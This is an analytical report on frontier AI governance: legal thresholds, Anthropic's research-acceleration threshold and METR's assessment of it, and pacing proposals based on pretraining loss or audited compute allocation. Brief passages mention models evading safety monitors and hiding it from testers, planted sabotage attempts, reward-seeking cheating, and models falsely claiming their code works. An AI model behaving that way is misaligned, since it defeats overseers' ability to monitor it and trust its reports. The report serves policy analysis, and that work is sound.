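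The report's main advice is to choose the kind of threshold that fits the rule's purpose. To protect start-ups, a legislature can exempt small companies. To prevent misuse, it can base the rule on tests for the ability that someone might misuse, like those the NSA runs in secret under Trump's June order. But a law can't require a company to handle its training data carefully if the company only learns after release that the law applies. Compute may therefore remain the best trigger for duties that begin before or during training, with capability tests for those that begin at release.

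The report also recommends that officials be able to replace the measure as well as the number. Europe partly allows this, because the Commission can amend its list of other criteria and add new benchmarks. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass a new law. The legislature seems to have expected this, since it acknowledged in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

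### Regulating the company instead of the model

If no number reliably identifies the models a law should cover, the law could instead apply to everything that certain developers build. A company that spends billions of dollars a year on AI research is easy to identify, and it would still qualify if it trained a model efficiently. The law would cover all the Claude models of 2026, along with any that Anthropic uses internally and never releases. Developers would also have no reason to finish a training run just below a compute threshold, or to argue about whether an updated model is a new one.

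Bommasani and colleagues are sceptical of the usual ways of measuring a company's size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had fairly few employees in 2025, and DeepSeek had even fewer. A test based on total revenue or staff would also catch banks and carmakers that are only experimenting with AI. The paper's objection is to "customary" measures that ignore how the AI industry works, which leaves room for better ones. A law could count only what a company spends on AI research, or the total compute it uses for AI in a year. Either would separate a bank from an AI lab, though accountants would have to agree on what counts as AI research, and companies could move some of that research to affiliates. SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue, which partly closes that loophole.

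California's rule is partly company-based, because its heavier duties apply only to developers that train a model above the compute threshold and also meet a revenue test. A developer below the compute threshold avoids those duties however high its revenue. A broader rule would cover any AI developer that either trains a model above the threshold or has a large enough research budget. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53 and similar laws, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

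A company-based rule would still miss a small team that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by distilling a large one. If costs fall by a factor of six a year, hundreds of companies will be able to afford in two or three years what only a handful can afford now, and a law that covers only the biggest spenders will not cover the rest. A capability test would apply to them, but only if someone thinks to test their models.

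## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, and how it was judged to be met

The companies that build the leading models also test them for particular dangers, and since 2023 several have published their own capability thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability that would make a model dangerous in one way, so a company can apply it without deciding whether the model is AGI. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, had separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

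Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The third covers AI systems that could plausibly commit serious sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them access to sensitive assets, so it depends on use as well as ability. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically accelerates research.

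These thresholds settle some questions that definitions of AGI leave open, such as which expert the model has to replace. They still contain words like "significantly", and Anthropic doesn't name the tests that would show a model had crossed one. It explains in the policy that it can't give that kind of detail in advance because AI is developing too fast.

California and the European Union have given such frameworks legal force without setting the thresholds. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute defines that risk (roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident) but leaves the company to choose the thresholds. The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. A company that signs its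 safety chapter agrees to define measurable risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the AI Act.

Under SB 53, a company can break the law by ignoring a threshold it wrote itself, which gives it a reason to write vague thresholds. Anthropic's policy is largely outside this system. The company describes the policy as voluntary and says it deals with the definitions in laws like SB 53 in separate documents. Its board can also change the policy after consulting a trust that Anthropic set up to oversee the company's mission.

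### Two ways to reach the research threshold

The fourth threshold covers any field in which sudden progress could upset international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic applies it only to AI research, because it expects AI systems to be strongest there and because faster progress in AI would make all the other dangers arrive sooner. The company will consider the threshold met in either of two cases.

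In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. This is similar to AGI but narrower, because it compares the models only with one company's research staff.

The second case is about the speed of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of improvement in AI capabilities that is double what it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

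Anthropic defines "double the rate" as two years of normal progress in one. In its example, a developer normally triples the compute it uses each year, and better algorithms make each operation three times as useful, for a combined gain of a factor of 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate means a gain of 81 in one year, not 18. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

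This second test avoids the problem of uneven capability. A model with no memory of past conversations still counts towards the threshold if it speeds up research, and nobody has to list the abilities that make up general intelligence. But the test requires a way to measure progress.

### How benchmark scores become a rate of progress

Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that combines many benchmark results into one capability score for each model. Epoch AI builds the index with the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to compare models that share no benchmarks. It comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who had sat different papers. The basic formula is:

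expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known results at once. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If a is 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. The same score on a harder benchmark therefore indicates higher capability.

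The formula also shows why old benchmarks stop being useful. A model five units above a benchmark should score 99.3% and a model six units above it 99.8%. A few badly written questions would hide that difference, so developers need harder tests to keep measuring progress. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the two sets, so Anthropic's scores aren't directly comparable with public ones.

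To detect acceleration, an analyst plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. The acceleration is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the breakpoint and 19 points a year after it, progress accelerated by a factor of 1.9. Epoch AI has also fitted such lines, using a statistical penalty for complexity to decide whether the data justify a breakpoint. It compared them with several smooth curves, since progress can also speed up gradually.

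The ratio of the slopes doesn't depend on where the scale starts or how big a point is, but it does depend on the spacing between benchmarks. Nobody knows whether moving from 140 to 150 takes as much progress as moving from 150 to 160. If the method places the hardest benchmarks too far apart, recent progress will look faster than it was.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most thorough outside study of Anthropic's speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Its team was at the company between 12 August and 29 October and did roughly the work of two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount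 and AI use.

They also saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. One of the most useful things they learned was when each model became available to most employees. An analyst who saw only public launches would date some models too late and miss others completely.

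| Estimate | Recent progress as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment of most of METR's team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The earlier period runs from March 2024 to October 2025. The confidence interval in the first row looks fairly narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row better shows how much is unknown. Most of the variation comes from different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, which is the spacing problem again. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

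METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent rise and make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case adding those companies distorts the comparison and makes 1.4 too low. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

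The estimate had been rising for weeks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) traces it from at least 1.5 in a September system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) to about 1.7 in a later one, and then to METR's 1.9. Based on public models alone, he writes, one could still argue that there had been a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos and no lasting change, but the unreleased models made that harder to believe.

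### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the share.

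On one reading of the policy, this makes the threshold harder to reach. The policy compares progress with the rate Anthropic would *expect* without significant help from AI. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, that rate would be about 1.2 times the earlier one, and 1.9 is only about 1.6 times 1.2. The comparison with the fastest earlier period could lower the ratio further, because METR's baseline includes a relatively slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025. On a looser reading, the threshold is met because total speed has roughly doubled and AI is a substantial cause.

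A rival explanation involves no automation. In a comment on METR's report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train these models to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic's progress changed in a similar way in late 2025, so the company may have gained the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

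The objection fits the late-2025 timing well, and METR agrees that other factors mattered then. It also weakens one argument for automation, because OpenAI's higher speed lasted after 2024, so Anthropic's lasting speedup doesn't show that AI is the cause. METR's case for 80% must rest on other evidence. Readers can't examine that evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and redacted most of what METR found most informative.

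Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could still disclose where the redactions mattered. The things it listed as having seen but being unable to describe included measures of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

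METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that its conclusions are wrong, but readers have to take the 80% largely on trust.

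The benchmark estimates are also limited to well-specified tasks. The relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update on public models from 20 November. The update includes METR's "time horizon", which rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete take a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the gains remain exponential but that models are weaker at work requiring judgment.

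In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing which experiment to run is part of a research scientist's job, so these results suggest that the first route to the threshold, replacing the whole research staff, is still some way off. They matter less for the second route, doubling the rate of progress, because people can keep choosing the experiments if the rest of the work gets fast enough.

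### Why doubled progress needs much faster researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by perhaps a factor of ten.

Her calculation starts from the two sources of progress in Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms. Researchers mostly improve the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has to more than double to double the total. How much more depends on its normal share of progress, *s*:

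required speed-up of algorithmic progress = 1 + 1/s

If algorithms normally supply half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast, as in Anthropic's example. If they supply two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but uses a wider range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Next, she takes into account that researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't make discoveries twice as fast. She uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs, and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

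algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

With experiment compute on its old trend, output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The speed-up of labour is therefore between 4 and 9 times.

The last step accounts for keeping up the faster pace over time. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, and the faster they work, the sooner they run out of them. Sustaining the pace then takes more and more effort, but the human workforce grows only at its old rate, so the help from AI has to keep increasing. Cotra estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that after several months AI would need to make researchers about ten times faster. Each researcher would then do about ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination.

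The result is sensitive to the assumption of equal weights. If labour has an exponent of 0.7 and experiments 0.3, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 2.7 to 4.8. If the exponents are reversed, it becomes 10 to 39. In every case researchers must speed up more than progress does, but the figure of ten could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Cotra finds some support in informal Slack polls, in which Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because staff voted with emoji reactions and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it can't show that it did. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning models, most of the factor of ten disappears.

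Anthropic notes in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress, a distinction that is useful to anyone drafting a rule. A threshold based on productivity would be much easier to cross and might have been crossed months earlier. In July, Kwa (2026), also at METR, estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled what its researchers achieved. Others at METR disagreed. The eightfold growth figure Kwa used comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which cautions that it almost certainly overstates the real gain. The Sanders-Casar bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" could refer to either productivity or progress, so a company could be far past the threshold on one measure and well short of it on the other.

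### From "less than a factor of 2" to a threshold met

A benchmark trend is a lagging indicator of faster research. Researchers first have to find an improvement, train a model with it and test the result, and an analyst needs several such models to see that the trend has changed. Suppose scores normally rise by 10 points a year, that rate then doubles, and each model's score could be wrong by 3 points either way. After three months, the models are only 2.5 points ahead of the old trend, which is within the margin of error. The difference becomes clear only later in the year, after the company has been working at the new speed for months.

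*Leading* indicators change earlier. They include how quickly staff can run experiments, how much a new training method saves, and what the company predicts for models it hasn't finished. They give more warning, but changes in them are less certain to lead to more capable models.

In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had recommended that the company report more of these. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but considered the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also argued that the company had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

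By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had lowered its confidence in this judgment because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvement. According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

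METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but "about two", which METR suggested, would have been more informative, because none of the estimates is anywhere near accurate enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that they had not.

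Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it reported the next steps in its prospectus. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of that document. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened to it before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that, in the same filing, Anthropic said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

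METR released its assessment three days later, and Cotra concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing its research staff. The next day it told investors that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

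The two statements are consistent because the system card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's research as a whole. The policy also allows Anthropic to act on what it expects. Waiting for the benchmark trend to confirm the doubling would delay precautions by up to a year.

However, outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation, because the company didn't identify the future models or give the size and date of the acceleration it expects from them. Forecasts were also among the things METR could not describe. It's hard to tell whether the company's incentives favor declaring the threshold met. Doing so brings extra scrutiny, but a claim that AI is doubling the speed of its research may also attract investors. A false statement in a prospectus can make a company liable to investors, which gives the determination more legal weight than the policy it comes from.

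Anthropic's policy did not require anyone outside the company to agree with its judgement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who holds that post, wrote after METR's assessment that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to know exactly how much.

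### What the threshold required Anthropic to do

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical work on developing its models and use AI to search the logs for security problems and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans to fund ambitious security projects, examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies, and publish risk reports for at least one independent expert to review. It had finished one item on its list before the determination. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, by 6 October it had built an automated system that it judged at least as good as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined at finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards.

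Most of these are goals. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public aims it will grade itself on, not "hard commitments". The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, and safeguards against a company's own staff, including its chief executive. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone, because a company that stopped to meet them might just let less careful competitors take the lead.

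The requirement for external review is firmer, but it may not apply yet. Anthropic must obtain a review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Because Anthropic based its determination on future models, it can hold that the threshold has been met but that no existing model is highly capable, in which case no review is required. METR's review of the August report shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept outside scrutiny anyway.

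Meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to pause. Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment as needed if it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Before proceeding, it must make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and it warns that it will often lack the information to know whether it does.

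On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Two days later, the July version of the policy was still current on the company's website, and Anthropic had not yet made the change on human control that it had told investors it was considering.

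## Proposals to limit frontier models by training loss and use of compute

By late 2026, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted the industry to be able to slow down while safety research caught up. People in the field call this "pacing". Companies that agree to slow down together need a shared measure of how advanced a model is, or each will suspect the others of going further. Training compute is a poor measure because better methods keep producing more capable models with less compute.

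OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for coordinated limits on 6 September, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. According to Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, he wanted mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Mink thought the plan needed specifics. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made a specific proposal that companies compare their models by pretraining loss. It also revealed OpenAI's figures, though companies normally keep such figures secret.

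### How pretraining loss works

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this. AI Engineer's *pretraining and midtraining*, a technical guide, gives the usual formula, in which each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

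Suppose a model gives the next three tokens of a sentence probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and the loss is their average, 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, which here is 4. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 50%, 50% and 25%, for a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. OpenAI reports its figures as "log-perplexity", which is another name for the loss.

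Pachocki supports the measure by arguing that a good predictor of text is also a good compressor of it, and that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training such a compressor. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models assign to the correct token has risen from 37% to 47%.

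OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own computer code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one.

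This sevenfold acceleration doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from later stages of training, especially the reinforcement learning that produced its reasoning models. The loss barely reflected that progress, so the earlier rate looks very slow and the recent one very fast by comparison.

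The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact, because recent models train on more code and the test consists of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of openly downloadable models on code, web pages and other text. The type of text made little difference to his results, which offers some reassurance about OpenAI's.

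### Pachocki's "common limits"

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. He doesn't specify numbers, but developers might, hypothetically, agree not to train a model to a loss below 0.70 until their monitoring systems catch 99% of the sabotage attempts that testers plant. The limit would then drop to 0.65, with a harder milestone.

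Loss has a clear advantage over training compute because a limit on loss still applies when training becomes more efficient. A developer that finds a way to train the same model with a sixth of the compute may drop below a compute threshold, but the model's loss stays the same. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has also remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Kaplan, who replied for Anthropic on 4 December, calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A developer can therefore predict when a model will reach a limit and stop in time.

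*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Losses are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to any particular danger that someone could test for, and they don't reflect progress outside pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, because some text is inherently unpredictable.

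Because training loss isn't linked to particular dangers, it is hard to decide where to set a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can say in hindsight that mathematical breakthroughs began at a loss of about 0.76, but it has no comparable figure for designing a pathogen or escaping from a test environment. Larsen and colleagues are less troubled by this, because they think there are already enough reasons to slow down. On that view, the limit could be the loss of today's best model.

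### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve alongside his reply. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, only the slopes of the two curves are comparable because each company measures loss on its own data with its own code.

His first objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning. He compared the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI, the capability index that Anthropic also uses to track its rate of progress:

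| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A training loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which was far more capable. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

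Ivanov fitted a formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to predict a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A cap on loss would therefore have roughly halved progress. Ivanov doubts whether the result carries over to closed models. The slowdown could well be smaller under a real cap, because companies would put more money and talent into reinforcement learning.

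The limit could also fail without anyone breaking it. Larsen and colleagues consider it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change a model's loss by altering its training data or how the test presents the text. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z because it assigns zero probability to every token containing one. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite. The model would pass any loss limit but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but might not be able to tell whether a company had changed how it splits text into tokens for good technical reasons or to raise its loss.

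The third objection is that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. Faisal says the likely result is smaller pretrained models with heavier training on top. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text, while reinforcement learning rewards it for results, including results it gets by cheating. If Kaplan is right that reinforcement learning is more dangerous, a cap could slow progress and still make each new model riskier.

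Larsen and colleagues raise a further problem, which they call "overhang". During a pause in pretraining, researchers would keep discovering better algorithms without using them. A company could then catch up very quickly if the limit were relaxed or if it broke the limit, and a thief could steal the unused discoveries in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because the time gained may outweigh the harm from the later jump, and they would add a limit on algorithmic research. Larsen and Westover had each helped write a rival plan two weeks earlier, so they are not neutral judges.

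Mowshowitz complained in November that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative. According to Faisal, Kaplan now proposes using three measures together: a capability score for the finished model, such as the ECI; direct tests of whether the model can evade safety monitors; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the figures, including those for unreleased models.

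This mix is closer to what people fear, but its parts are harder to turn into limits. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration included values above and below a limit of 2. In a test of whether a model can evade monitors, a model that is good at evasion might also be good at hiding it from the testers. A limit on loss is cruder, but honest testers who run the same text through the same model will get the same number.

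### Limiting what companies use compute for

The rival plan restricts the compute that companies spend on improving models, rather than the models themselves. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes moving most of that compute to other uses, mainly serving customers. The plan needs a definition of the work it restricts, and *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to provide one.

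The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. It would be almost impossible to evade, but it would also restrict safety research and public access to models. Westover and Sheffield value public access because it spreads both power and information about what the models can do. They therefore exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development. When in doubt, they count an activity, because they would rather include something harmless than miss something that speeds up AI. It hardly matters whether they count work that takes very little compute. Dean and Larsen similarly count any compute with "any positive capabilities effects", even if the work also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models, and running AI agents that help with any of these.

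Some borderline cases are fairly clear under these principles. If a safety team trains a model to stop claiming that its code works when it doesn't, the training counts as a capabilities activity. The aim is honesty, but a model that recognises its failures will also write better code. Testing how often the model makes false claims would not count, as long as nobody uses the results to train a stronger model.

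Suppose a company adapts an existing model to fill in insurance forms. This looks like narrow product development and would be exempt. But if the company trains the model on thousands of office programs so that it can handle any form, the model becomes better at using computers in general, and the exemption no longer fits. The exemption also doesn't fit if the company reuses the data to train its next general model.

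The insurance case shows why the paper prefers to include too much, since a company could otherwise relabel a lot of valuable research as product work. The honesty case shows the drawback of this approach, because a company with a fixed allowance for capabilities activities would have to count honesty training against the same allowance as its next model, and might drop the honesty training first.

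### A fortnightly account of compute

Dean and Larsen's scheme starts with a log of every job a company runs on its AI chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, the type of chip and who started the job, along with details such as the model or data involved. If an AI agent launched the job, the entry points back to that agent. The company converts the hours to a common unit, because a newer chip does more in an hour, and then AI systems and people sort the jobs into categories. Every two weeks or so it publishes the totals, which an outside auditor verifies. Their example of a company without pacing looks like this:

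| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Research and development that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Customers' use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Other use by customers | 19% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The first two rows make up the 66% that counts as capabilities research. With pacing, that share falls to 20%, and the share for serving customers rises to 51%.

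This large cut applies to the share of compute used for capabilities research, so the amount can still grow as the company's total grows. If total compute triples in a year, as in the example in Anthropic's policy, 20% of the new total equals 60% of the old one, almost as much as the company used for capabilities research before the cut. The limit would still slow progress, because without it the company would have more than three times as much compute for this research. To hold capabilities research at a fixed level, a regulator would have to lower the percentage every year or cap the chip-hours directly.

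Cheating is a bigger concern. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They are especially worried about companies renting compute elsewhere and misclassifying capabilities work, which they say a company could do without an outright lie. With additional measures, they argue, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports 20% might be at 26%, still far below 66%.

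One safeguard is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from the non-capabilities category, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. If a tenth of that category's compute belongs to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects is mislabelled is about 96%, falling to 45% if the share is a fiftieth. The sample would expose large-scale cheating fairly reliably, provided the projects are described honestly enough for readers to recognise it.

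Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the account in documents where misreporting has consequences, starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible. Executives who risk liability for a false figure have a reason to check their staff's classifications.

An auditor could use the same logs to check a third kind of pacing, in which a company waits a set number of days before using a new model for AI research. Faisal reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed such a delay. The auditor could look for research jobs that the new model started before the waiting period ended.

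### Anthropic's September measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research AI leads, its oversight of AI agents, and its allocation of compute. It estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic's own models did the rating, and a model may rate a similar model's work too generously. Whether an agent "led" a project is also a matter of judgement when a person chooses the question and the agent does everything else. The rise from under 1% to 26% is more convincing than the 26% itself, because a consistent bias would affect both months and could hardly explain so large an increase. The figure measures work rather than progress, so if Claude leads mostly routine projects, 26% of the work may produce much less than 26% of the improvement in the next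 model.

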